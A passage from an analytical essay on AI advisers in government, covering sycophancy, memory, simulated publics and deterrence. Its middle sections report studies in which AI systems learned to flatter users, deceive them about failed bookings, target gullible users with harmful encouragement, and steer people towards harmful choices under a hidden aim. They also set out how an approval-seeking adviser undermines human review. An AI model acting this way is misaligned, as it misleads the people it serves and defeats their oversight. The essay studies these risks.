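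Toma and Bell tried two aids. One put two programmes side by side, and the other converted the total cost into an annual cost for each person affected. On average, the aids raised the response by 0.20 percentage points, to about 0.53 per cent. At that rate, a programme with twice the impact would seem about 44 per cent more valuable. The policymakers probably did not mean to ignore impact. They seem to have found large totals hard to judge in isolation, and a simple division made this easier. The same aids worked on members of the public, which further suggests that they address a common difficulty rather than a personal one.

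These experiments do not rule out that knowing the individual official would help. The quarter of Brazilian officials who did not change their estimates might have responded to an argument chosen for them. To find out, researchers would have to give some officials a standard aid and others one fitted to their own habits of thought, then compare the quality of their decisions. Measuring only how many officials accepted the advice would not be enough, because a tailored message could persuade more of them to accept a bad recommendation.

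Experiments with AI advice in government have mostly studied officials who handle individual cases, not those who decide policy. In *"Just Like I Thought"* (2023), Friso Selten and colleagues gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations of how the system had reached its conclusions did not increase their trust. Such a system would therefore have the least influence when an officer's intuition was wrong and the recommendation could correct it.

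## Advisers that learn what the decision-maker likes to hear

The Dutch police officers trusted a system more when it confirmed what they already believed. That system was a mock-up and could not learn from their reactions, but a commercial AI system can, because its developer may train it on users' ratings or keep whichever version users like best. If people like advice partly because it agrees with them, an AI adviser may learn to predict what each person wants to hear, although nobody asked it to.

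### How approval rewards a model of the reader

After training a language model on a large amount of text, developers usually adjust it with feedback. People rate its answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more likely. The raters may be paid annotators or ordinary users who click thumbs up or thumbs down. The training process has no access to their reasons, so a thumbs up for a flattering answer has the same effect as one for a correct answer.

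Suppose an AI flood adviser serves many ministers, who rate each briefing as soon as they have read it, before the levee has failed or held. Half of them lean towards evacuating and half against. They approve of 80 per cent of the briefings that support their leaning and 50 per cent of those that oppose it. An adviser that cannot tell the ministers apart gets 65 per cent approval whatever it recommends, so it loses nothing by following the river gauges. If it guesses each minister's leaning correctly with probability *q*, and always recommends what it thinks she wants, its approval rate is

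0.8*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5 + 0.3*q*.

That is 65 per cent if it guesses at random and 80 per cent if it is always right. Predicting the minister better raises its score, so training strengthens its reliance on any clue that helps, such as how she phrases a question or what she asked last week. At first this is only a behavioural model, which links certain words to a click. It starts to resemble a psychological model when the system picks up traits, such as a need for reassurance, that predict her approval in new situations.

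Ministers also approve of accuracy when they can recognise it, and rewarding advisers for that is harmless. Problems arise when ministers reward advisers for anything else they approve of.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly had a small, safety-trained language model talk to users simulated by other language models, then retrained it on those users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Within a few rounds, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and claimed that failed travel bookings had gone through. On political questions, it learned to infer the user's opinion from her question and agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

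In a further experiment, only some of the users seeking emotional support rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Even when the gullible users were just 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to identify them and give them harmful encouragement, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. It still did this when the researchers removed the statement that these users were gullible, so it could identify them from other clues.

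The model trained with 2 per cent of such users scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. A ministry that tested a similar adviser on a few dozen confident officials might also find nothing wrong, and learn little about how it would treat an insecure minister. Filtering the training data did not reliably help. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling.

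Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way than users, who reveal a good deal about themselves in the conversations they then rate. The model generally has no information about the particular annotator who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most annotators share.

The researchers designed some of their simulated users to reward bad answers, so the experiment shows what models can learn in training if such people exist, but not how many there are. The models were also small, though the same thing happened with a larger one of 27 billion parameters.

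### Do people reward flattery?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested real people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first found that 11 language models endorsed the actions users described about 50 per cent more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases.

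Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed either to support them or to find fault. Afterwards, those with the supportive chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. The two groups called their chatbots objective or fair about equally often, so those who were flattered do not seem to have noticed it.

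The comparison probably exaggerates how much people prefer flattery to honest advice. The critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and some participants may have disliked being accused unfairly. A balanced adviser might have been rated more highly. Even so, a developer who trained on these ratings would have reinforced the flattering chatbot.

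A chatbot doesn't need a profile of someone to tell her that she acted reasonably, only an account of what she did. Cheng and colleagues found no personality trait or attitude to AI that clearly changed the effect. A minister could therefore receive flattering advice from a system that knows nothing about her beyond her question.

### What memory adds

Many chatbots now keep notes on their users and use them in later conversations. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of such systems, defines "memory-induced sycophancy" as letting a user's stored beliefs or traits inappropriately influence an answer that should be neutral and factual.

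*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect using real conversations. Thirty-eight students at American colleges used a chatbot for two weeks, sending it an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave several models either a student's conversations or a short profile drawn from them, and asked for advice on a standard set of personal disputes. The profiles increased excessive agreement by 45 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent in GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable even after invented conversations that had nothing to do with the student, which suggests that a long conversation can increase agreement even when it reveals nothing about the user.

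Political explanations gave a different result. Students rated how closely explanations by two of the models reflected their own views. Access to a student's conversations moved the explanations towards her views only when the model could infer those views correctly. The shift was then roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred the politics of 71 per cent of the students somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45 per cent. A system can therefore praise a minister's caution without knowing her, but it needs an accurate model of her views to slant an account of flood policy towards her politics.

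*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) found that the way a system stores its notes also matters. The researchers, from the AI company Writer, generated conversations in which a user voices a plausible mistake. They passed these through three commercial memory systems, which reduce a conversation to a few short notes. They then asked language models related questions and counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the notes switched to the answer the user's mistake favoured when it had them. The results for GPT-5.2 were as follows.

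| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the increase to compression, since the notes tend to keep the user's claim and lose the correction. Suppose the minister says that the levee is safe, and the adviser explains why it may not be. A note that reads "minister considers the levee safe" omits the explanation. An adviser needs to know what she believes to correct it, but this note may lead the system to agree with her instead. With Mem0, the rate on the moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake or argued against it. If the user had accepted the correction, however, the rate fell from 42.1 to 6.9 per cent.

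The figures for moral questions are less alarming for an adviser than they look. The notes recorded a principle the user held, and an adviser to an elected minister should give her principles some weight. The test used dilemmas on which most people agree, so switched answers counted as mistakes, but a minister's trade-off between lives and working days has no agreed answer. The science column is a better guide to whether a remembered belief will distort a forecast, and the increase there is small. Memory can also help, because accurate notes often led models to correct their own errors. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether a system uses a memory when appropriate and otherwise ignores, limits or updates it.

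The closest evidence on government comes from small tests in AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*. The group, which campaigns for accountable use of algorithms, had a chatbot help a policy analyst reply to the offices of two German politicians about AI regulation. Both offices asked for an evidence-based answer. The chatbot expressed medium confidence both times, but it told the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and the office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, that it favoured caution.

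Each office had also mentioned its own worries about regulation, so the politicians' names may not explain the reversal. AlgorithmWatch adds that similar changes made no such difference in some other tests. But officials may well supply this kind of information, since some guidance written for them recommends telling the chatbot which minister a paper is for. Ministers can also supply it themselves. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends an hour or two a day using chatbots to structure his thoughts, although his ministry says he does not use them in his official role.

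### An adviser with a hidden aim

A sycophantic adviser supports what the minister already wanted to do. An AI adviser might instead steer her towards a different choice, for instance because the company that runs it has something to sell. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on how much such an adviser can sway people's decisions.

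The study's 233 participants each considered three imaginary situations. About half of the participants were given purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and the rest were given emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options included a product that probably did not exist and one with hidden subscription fees. Participants rated the four options, discussed them with an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

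All the agents ran on GPT-4o. The neutral agent had instructions to serve the user's interests. The manipulative agent had one of the harmful options as a secret target. Its scoring scheme gave it 100 points if the participant chose the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third agent had the same target and scoring, plus a list of 11 psychological tactics such as flattery, guilt and false urgency.

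| Agent | Purchases: switched to a harmful option | Purchases: switched to the good option | Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | Emotional problems: switched to the good option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The differences in harmful switches between the neutral agent and the other two are fairly large, with a Cohen's *h* (a standard measure of the gap between two proportions) of 0.64 to 0.68. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These figures come from the paper's detailed results, but its abstract gives the neutral agent's rate of harmful switches for purchases as 35.8 per cent, which would make the gap for purchases smaller.

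Most participants found the manipulative agents helpful. Among those discussing purchases, 13 per cent of people with the plain manipulative agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29 per cent of people whose agent had the list of tactics. The list did not increase harmful choices, and it may have made the manipulation easier to notice.

Sabour and colleagues gave all three agents the participant's scores on a short personality test. The neutral agent led many participants to the good option and the other two led many away from it, so the agent's aim made a great difference. The experiment cannot show how much the personality scores contributed, because every agent had them. None of the five traits clearly predicted whose choices would shift. The traits may not have mattered, or the agents may have adapted to all of them equally well.

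These results may not apply to officials. The participants, recruited through WeChat and the survey platform Prolific, were choosing unbranded products for an imaginary person, with nothing at stake and nobody else to ask. A minister hears from civil servants and opponents, and has firm opinions on subjects she knows. Participants were more likely to stick with a good choice on emotional problems than on purchases, perhaps because they trusted their intuition more on emotional problems. However, ministers often have to decide quickly on unfamiliar subjects, and they may rely on one adviser for years, whereas the participants had only three conversations.

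The researchers also told their agents to manipulate people. Simulations by Williams and colleagues suggest that training on approval can produce similar behaviour without such an instruction, but the aim there was a good rating, and harm to the user was a by-product.

### When approval stops being evidence

A minister's most obvious protection against a bad adviser is to read the briefing and reject it if it looks wrong. Kumar and Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that this protection weakens when the adviser knows how she judges briefings.

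In one example, an AI system designs a city's transit network. Engineers test it first on data from an invented city, then on stranger data to see whether it still works. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting figures and arguments. The engineers must then decide whether to run the system on the real city and build what it proposes.

Kumar and Garrabrant think this should depend partly on whether the system models people. The city wants a network that works, but the reviewers can check only whether the design looks good to them in the time they have. If the system models transit but not the reviewers, a design that looks good probably is good, because the system had no way to target their approval directly. If it also models the reviewers, it can win their approval with a design that merely looks good, which may be easier to produce. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a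 student who studies past tests instead of the subject. As he gets better at passing tests, an examiner can infer less from his marks about what he knows.

The same reasoning applies to a minister judging a briefing. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a briefing is sound, once she has approved it, are

odds(sound | approved) = odds(sound) × P(approved | sound) / P(approved | unsound).

Suppose that 60 of every 100 briefings are sound. If the adviser knows only about floods, the decision-maker approves 90 per cent of the sound briefings and 20 per cent of the unsound ones. That is 54 sound briefings and 8 unsound ones, so an approved briefing has an 87 per cent chance of being sound. Now suppose the adviser learns what persuades her and uses it in every briefing. She approves 95 per cent of the sound briefings and 80 per cent of the unsound ones, or 57 and 32. An approved briefing now has a 64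 per cent chance of being sound, barely higher than the 60 per cent chance it had before she read it.

The adviser can bring this about without lying. It might begin a weak case against evacuating the town with a true account of what the last evacuation cost, because it has learned that she stops asking questions after that. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that modelling people is close to manipulating them. The audit argument doesn't depend on this warning, because it requires only a system that seeks approval and has learned how to get it.

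Removing the model of people only partly solves the problem. If the engineers reject a flawed design, adjust the system and try again, they may end up with a version whose flaws they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this much less worrying than a system that itself aims to please the reviewers. That seems right for a few rounds of redesign. But training on users' ratings repeats the selection over thousands of conversations, which is how Williams and colleagues' model came to recognise gullible users.

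### Other ways to judge the adviser

The minister can judge an adviser by the accuracy of its forecasts as well as by whether she likes them. By morning the levee has failed or held, and she can compare that with the forecast. Suppose an adviser keeps telling her that the chance of failure is 5 per cent, because she likes to hear it, when it is really 35 per cent. The probability that the levee holds on ten such nights in a row is 0.65¹⁰, or about 1 in 74, so she would probably soon notice that the forecasts were too low. But she will decide on a floodway only once, the results may arrive after she has left office, and nobody will ever observe the results of a reform she rejected.

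Debate between rival advisers, which Alexander George recommended, is a quicker check. An official who wants to evacuate has a reason to point out what the briefing left out. But the rivals must not share the same fault. If two AI advisers have learned from the minister's approval, both will tend to agree with her and so with each other. AlgorithmWatch has a related concern that officials who ask chatbots similar questions get similar answers, which can look like a consensus.

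Kumar and Garrabrant could accept all this, since they want an audit that does not depend on the human judgement the system has learned to predict, and outcomes or independent rivals can provide one. The audit argument is therefore strongest when the minister has neither, which may be her situation at 5.30 p.m. with an evacuation order due at six.

Another reply is that an adviser who knows nothing about his reader may fail to make himself understood. The CIA's early bulletins for Kennedy often went unread, however good they were. Suppose the minister receives 60 sound briefings and 40 unsound ones. She approves only 30 of the sound ones, because the rest confuse her, and 8 of the unsound ones. The adviser then learns that she reads maps more easily than tables, and using maps raises her approval of sound briefings to 90 per cent without changing her approval of unsound ones. She now approves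 54 sound briefings. Her approval is also better evidence of a briefing's quality, because the chance that an approved briefing is sound rises from 79 to 87 per cent.

An adviser's knowledge of the decision-maker can make her approval a better or worse sign that a briefing is sound, depending on whether it helps sound briefings more than unsound ones. A clear map makes a good case easier to follow and may also make the gaps in a bad one easier to spot. Knowing that she dreads another week of mocking headlines can help an adviser persuade her to accept either a good case or a bad one. To see which effect is occurring, a ministry could review the briefings that later proved wrong and count how many she approved before and after the adviser began keeping notes on her.

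## Predicting how the public will respond

An adviser who knows nothing about the minister still has to make assumptions about how the public will respond. A benefit worth £1,000 a year costs £10 million a year if all 10,000 entitled people claim it, and £6 million if 60 per cent do. A vaccine that protects 90 per cent of the people who take it protects 45 per cent of the population if half take it. The public can also stop a policy altogether. In December 2018, after weeks of "yellow vest" protests, France abandoned a fuel tax rise planned for January 2019. Any forecast of such outcomes contains a third-party model, even if it is only an unstated assumption that people will carry on as before.

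### The Lucas critique

In a 1976 paper, "Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique", the economist Robert Lucas argued that past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people adjust their behaviour to the policy they expect. Economists now call this the Lucas critique.

Suppose the flood minister wants to pay for the floodway by raising the tax on house sales from 2 to 4 per cent. People in the region sell 1,000 houses a year at an average of £200,000, so the tax brings in £4 million. Her adviser finds that when the government raised the rate to 3 per cent for twelve months some years ago, sales fell from 1,000 to 700. He concludes that each extra percentage point reduces sales by 300, so a rate of 4 per cent would leave only 400. He forecasts that doubling the rate would reduce revenue, and advises against it.

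But the earlier rise was temporary, and many owners waited for it to end, which nobody can do if the rise is permanent. Suppose each point of a permanent rise reduces sales by only 50.

| Assumption about owners | Houses sold | Revenue at 4 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| They do not react | 1,000 | £8.0 million |
| They react as they did to the temporary rise | 400 | £3.2 million |
| They react to a permanent rise | 900 | £7.2 million |

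The adviser's record and arithmetic were accurate, but he wrongly treated 300 sales per point as a fixed fact about homeowners, when it depended on their expecting the rate to fall again. In a similar example from Lucas, firms respond differently to a tax credit for business investment depending on how long they think it will last.

His remedy was to model whatever stays the same when the policy changes, mainly what people want and what they can afford, and to predict their behaviour from that. The case for a psychological model of the minister who had never started a floodway is similar, but the homeowners' reasons are much simpler. The adviser needs to know that owners prefer to pay less tax and whether they expect the rise to last, but not what any of them fears. The adviser also has to assume something about how well they plan, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone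 isn't enough to tell people's goals from their mistakes. Economists have often assumed that people plan well, and their forecasts are less accurate when people don't.

### From one number to 40,000 residents

The simplest useful model of the public is an elasticity, the percentage by which sales of a product change when its price rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity for cigarettes is −0.4, a 10 per cent price rise cuts sales by about 4 per cent. This figure is enough to forecast the revenue from a small tax rise, but it does not show who pays the tax.

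Estimates for groups, usually from surveys, can show how the public will respond. Suppose a survey suggests that 80 per cent of the river town's 40,000 residents would leave if the minister ordered an evacuation. She can use the total, 32,000, to estimate traffic. A breakdown might show that 27,000 of the 30,000 residents with a car would leave, but only 5,000 of the 10,000 without one, so she would know that she needs buses.

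A model can also represent each resident separately, which may matter when people watch one another, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 with an imaginary crowd of rioters. Suppose that on a street of ten households, the first leaves as soon as the order comes, the second after seeing one household go, the third after seeing two go, and so on. All ten leave. If the second household waits for two others to go, only the first leaves. This change raises the average number of departures a household waits for only from 4.5 to 4.6, so a survey average would hardly distinguish the two streets. A simulation of individuals could, but only with an exact figure for every household, which nobody has. In practice, the minister can use it as a warning that a small surprise could lead nearly everyone to leave or nearly everyone to stay.

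### Simulating respondents with language models

Language models have made it inexpensive to simulate individuals. In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early language model, short first-person backstories containing demographic details and had it answer survey questions as each person. Because the model's training text over-represents some groups, they chose backstories to match the makeup of the real population. They called this "silicon sampling" and found that GPT-3 could reproduce patterns of opinion across many American groups.

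*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that Bisbee and colleagues showed that simulated answers can misrepresent how much opinion varies within a population, and that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that a model's answers depend on the order and labelling of the options.

A demographic backstory leaves out most of what makes one person differ from another. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested how much predictions improve when a language model is given more information about each person. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, covering their life stories and views on society. The participants also completed surveys, played games for money and took part in five experiments. The researchers then gave the model what they knew about each person, except the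 answer it had to predict. Two weeks later they put the same questions to the participants again, because people do not always give the same answer twice.

The paper's 2026 revision, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, gives these results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

| Basis for the prediction | Share of answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
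| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version of this work became known for a figure of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the figure gives the model's accuracy as a percentage of the participants' own consistency, not the share of answers the model got right.

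Predictions based on demographic details were hardly more accurate than assuming that everybody gives the most common answer. Using the interview and survey together closed about two-thirds of the gap between that accuracy and the consistency of people's own answers. Interviews much shorter than two hours would have been enough, since deleting 80 per cent of each transcript lowered the accuracy of the interview-based predictions only to 67.1 per cent. Decision trees, a much simpler statistical method, reached 72.6 per cent using demographic details and other survey answers. However, they had to be trained on other participants' answers to the same question, which an adviser will not have for a new policy.

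These are opinions, but the effect of a tax or benefit depends on what people do. The study came closest to measuring behaviour in its games, in which participants decided, for example, how much of a sum to share with someone else. The richer information did not improve predictions of these choices, and no simulation based on prompts alone did better than predicting the average choice for everyone. On average, the simulated players stayed too close to the choice that would earn them the most money. If the same fault affects policy forecasts, they will overestimate tax avoidance and underestimate how many people never get round to claiming a benefit.

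### Predicting the effect of a message

An adviser often needs to know how much a policy or message will change people's answers, not only what they are now. In the working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict such changes in 70 American survey experiments. They gave it a fictional participant's age, education, ethnicity, sex, party and ideology, the text that real participants had read, and the answer scale, then asked it to estimate how that person would respond. They repeated this for different versions of the text and compared the average answers. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85.

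*Nature* published the final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, in July 2026, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. It did almost as well on studies that nobody had made public before its training data ended, so it was not simply recalling results. But it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Human forecasters also overestimate effects, according to taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*

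A model can make this error even when its predictions correlate highly with the real effects. If four messages raise vaccination by 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points, and the model predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is perfect. A minister could use the forecast to choose the best message, but if she used it to order extra vaccine, she would order twice as much as she needed. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, simulations based on demographic details overestimated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and those based on interviews and surveys by 4.9.

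The correlation was also lower for a second set of 15 very large studies, though the model still did about as well as pooled expert forecasts. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) predicted the outcomes of 276 experiments in real settings with 78 per cent accuracy. Their method was less accurate for experiments on ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas, which are common subjects in politics.

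### Where simulated publics go wrong

The most thorough test on current politics is Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026). Pew used Claude Opus 4.6 to build an AI "digital twin" for each of several thousand members of its American panel. Pew gave the model each person's demographic details and voting history, 71 further facts from an earlier survey, and another model's commentary on the person's profile. The model then answered three of Pew's 2026 surveys, one question at a time.

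Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points. They overstated approval of President Trump (46 per cent, compared with an actual 34) and understated the share of Americans who had heard a lot about data centres (3 per cent, compared with 25). On nearly half the questions, at least one possible answer received no responses from the twins. People chose "not sure" about four times as often as their twins did. In a companion analysis, *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), Pew reports that 98 per cent of the twins said China gained more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42 per cent of real adults.

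The twins' errors ran in different directions, so an adviser could not correct for them by adjusting every estimate the same way. The twins somewhat exaggerated worry about healthcare costs and greatly understated worry about electricity prices. The direction of error also varied by model. GPT-5.1 made the public look more extreme than it was, and Claude Opus 4.6 made it look more moderate.

Pew's method may not show language models at their best. Its *Methodology* (2026) acknowledges that models generally do better when researchers ask them directly for the overall result, but Pew used twins to see which people and subjects the model got wrong. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an example of the difference. When researchers asked a model 200 separate times for a single answer, it gave A every time. When they asked it once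 how the answers would divide, it correctly gave 70 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B. A minister who wants only a total can therefore get a better estimate by asking the model for it than by simulating individuals and adding up their answers.

Results also vary a good deal by subject and country. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes 57 surveys in which simulated consumers ranked personal-care products almost as reliably as real consumers did. It also describes a test on a European survey in which the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages rose from about zero to 0.52 when the researchers told the model which country each person lived in.

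Even a purpose-built system may add little to simpler methods. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error by the share of predicted answers that would have to move to another option to match the real distribution. On new questions from survey families the system had already seen, its error was 4.5 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for an ordinary statistical model using demographic details and 5.6 per cent for the national figure alone.

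Researchers are nevertheless applying simulations to policy. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) uses simulated adults with different levels of skill to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy, and cites other simulations of a universal basic income and of ways to reduce vaccine hesitancy. All such systems are open to a version of the Lucas critique, because their training text records how people reacted to earlier policies, and people may react differently to new ones. A language model may have an advantage over a fitted elasticity, since its training text also includes explanations of why people delay a house sale. But Pew's twins did badly on recent events, and a minister is most likely to want a forecast when something new has happened.

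### Asking people

The minister can also ask the public. A survey measures what people currently think, and a consultation lets them raise points that nobody thought to put in a survey. Until recently, officials had to read and sort consultation replies by hand. According to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a British government page, this could take months and cost up to £100,000 per consultation, and the government runs about 500 a year.

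Consult, an AI tool built by the British government, speeds up the sorting of consultation responses. BetaNews' *UK government uses AI 'Humphrey' tool to review consultation responses* describes an early trial in Scotland, on rules for non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Consult proposed themes from more than 2,000 responses, officials corrected the themes, and Consult then assigned each response to one. The government later used it on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. Sorting them took about two hours and cost £240, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

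Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, the journalist Elizabeth Greenberg reported for the technology news site DIGIT. That is about a second and a half per response, so they can't have reread them all. She also reported that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. This comparison favours Consult, because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other. The figures suggest that some expert would usually have made the same choice as Consult, but they do not show that Consult's choices were better than the experts'.

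Counting themes also has limits. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so the number who raise a complaint does not show how many people share it. A response from one engineer who knows that a culvert is blocked may matter more than 5,000 from people angry about their bills, and officials could miss it if they looked only at the totals. But they can still go back and read her response. A simulated resident could not have told them about the culvert unless somebody had already written about it.

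Asking residents for their views also has a democratic value that does not depend on accuracy. Pew Research Center argues in its discussion of AI polling that the point of a poll is to ask real people what they think, even if a model might one day imitate their answers well. Residents have a claim to speak for themselves, just as the minister does when she states her goals.

Simulations can still make a survey cheaper. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes researchers using them to find faults in a study before running it, and combining a small human sample with many simulated answers. In a simple version of the second method,

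estimate = model's average for everyone + (real average − model's average) among the people asked.

Suppose a model predicts that 88 per cent of the town would evacuate. Officials telephone 400 residents at random, and 70 per cent say they would go. The model had predicted 90 per cent for those same people, so the corrected estimate for the town is 88 + (70 − 90), or 68 per cent. If the 400 are a fair sample, this corrects the model's overall bias even if nobody can explain it. It does not correct for residents who say they will leave and then stay at home.

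### When the message is the policy

The minister needs only a total for many decisions, such as how much a tax will raise or how many doses to buy. She needs figures for groups to decide where to run buses or to see who loses from a reform. Emotions affect these figures, but forecasters can often predict the figures without identifying the emotions. If 40 per cent of the people entitled to a benefit don't claim it because they find the form humiliating, a pilot scheme will show take-up of 60 per cent whether or not anyone discovers why. Officials need to know the reason when they want to redesign the form, and they can find out by asking people who didn't claim.

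Crisis communication is harder, because at 6 p.m. the evacuation policy is mostly a radio announcement. If one wording persuades 70 per cent of residents to leave and another persuades 80, the difference is 4,000 people. The adviser cannot use hydrology to choose the wording, because some residents will remember the needless evacuation two years ago, and others will be afraid of burglars or refuse to leave a dog behind.

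Even so, the adviser needs to know about residents in general or in groups, not about any one person's weak points. In a 1990 review of research on public warnings, Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen advised officials to state what the danger is, where and when it will strike, what people should do, and who is giving the warning. The adviser can do this in any town. He can also address local fears openly by having the minister explain how the river tonight differs from last time, and say that police will patrol the empty streets and that the shelters take dogs.

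With no time for a survey, the adviser might have a language model compare two drafts. GPT-4 did best at ranking messages in Hewitt and colleagues' tests, though someone would need the same ability to pick the most effective lie. But those tests mostly measured survey answers, which may not predict whether people will leave home at night in an evacuation. In a commentary on the *Nature* paper, the economist Steve Bickley warns that simulated respondents lack local knowledge and may be especially unreliable in fast-moving events. The adviser would do better to write several accurate warnings in a dry month, test them on real residents of different districts, and keep the best one ready.

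The response to a warning also depends on the warnings before it. A levee with a 30 per cent chance of failing will hold seven times in ten, so most justified evacuations will look like false alarms. If the minister says that the levee is about to collapse, more people may leave tonight, but if it holds, fewer will believe her next time. If she gives the probability instead, residents who come home to dry houses have no reason to think that she misled them.

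## Predicting adversaries and foreign leaders

A hostile government plans against the minister it faces, whereas the residents of a river town only react to her evacuation order. The government chooses its moves by guessing hers, knows that she is guessing too, and may hide what it intends. Its past behaviour is therefore a weaker guide than the residents' is, and an adviser has to think about what it wants and believes.

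### A deterrence game

Suppose a general who rules a neighbouring state might seize a disputed island. The defence minister is deciding whether to station troops there, which would lower her payoff by 3. Not counting that reduction, the possible outcomes have these values.

| Outcome | Minister | General |
|---|---|---|
| He stays at home | 0 | 0 |
| He lands and she gives up the island | −20 | 10 |
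| He lands and she fights | −15 | −30 |

If the general lands, the minister will fight, because she would lose less in a war than by giving up the island. If he knows this, he expects to lose 30 by landing and nothing by staying at home, so he stays at home. Her adviser should tell her to save the 3. The adviser needs to know both sides' payoffs, but he can ignore the general's temper.

Now suppose the general doubts her resolve, perhaps because her predecessor gave up a similar island without a shot. If *r* is the chance he gives to her fighting, landing is worth

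10(1 − *r*) − 30*r* = 10 − 40*r*

to him, so he lands whenever *r* is below 0.25. If he puts it at 0.1, he expects to gain 6. He lands, she fights, and she loses 15. Troops on the island would have convinced him for 3, so the adviser should now recommend them, although every number in the table is the same as before.

The adviser will rarely know *r*, but he only has to judge whether it is below 0.25. If he puts the probability of that at *q*, the minister's expected loss from sending nobody is 15*q*, and the troops are worth sending when *q* is above 0.2.

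A different general might know that she would fight and be content to stay at home, but fear looking like a coward to his own officers if he did nothing while she fortified the island. If he would lose 35 from that humiliation and 30 from a war, he would choose war. Sending troops would deter a general who doubted she would fight, but it would provoke this one, and the minister would lose 18 from the troops and the war together.

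The general's pride enters the calculation as one more payoff. Anything that affects his choice must affect what he values, what he believes, or how well he reasons from them. Personality matters to an adviser as evidence about these things when better evidence is missing. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Llewellyn Thompson, who had been ambassador in Moscow and knew Nikita Khrushchev well, was less pessimistic about negotiation than President Kennedy. Thompson thought that Khrushchev would withdraw his missiles if he could claim to have saved Cuba from invasion. Kennedy could not have learned this from maps and missile counts. But he could act on Thompson's insight into what Khrushchev needed from a settlement without a theory of why Khrushchev needed it.

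### Forecasting, signalling and deceiving

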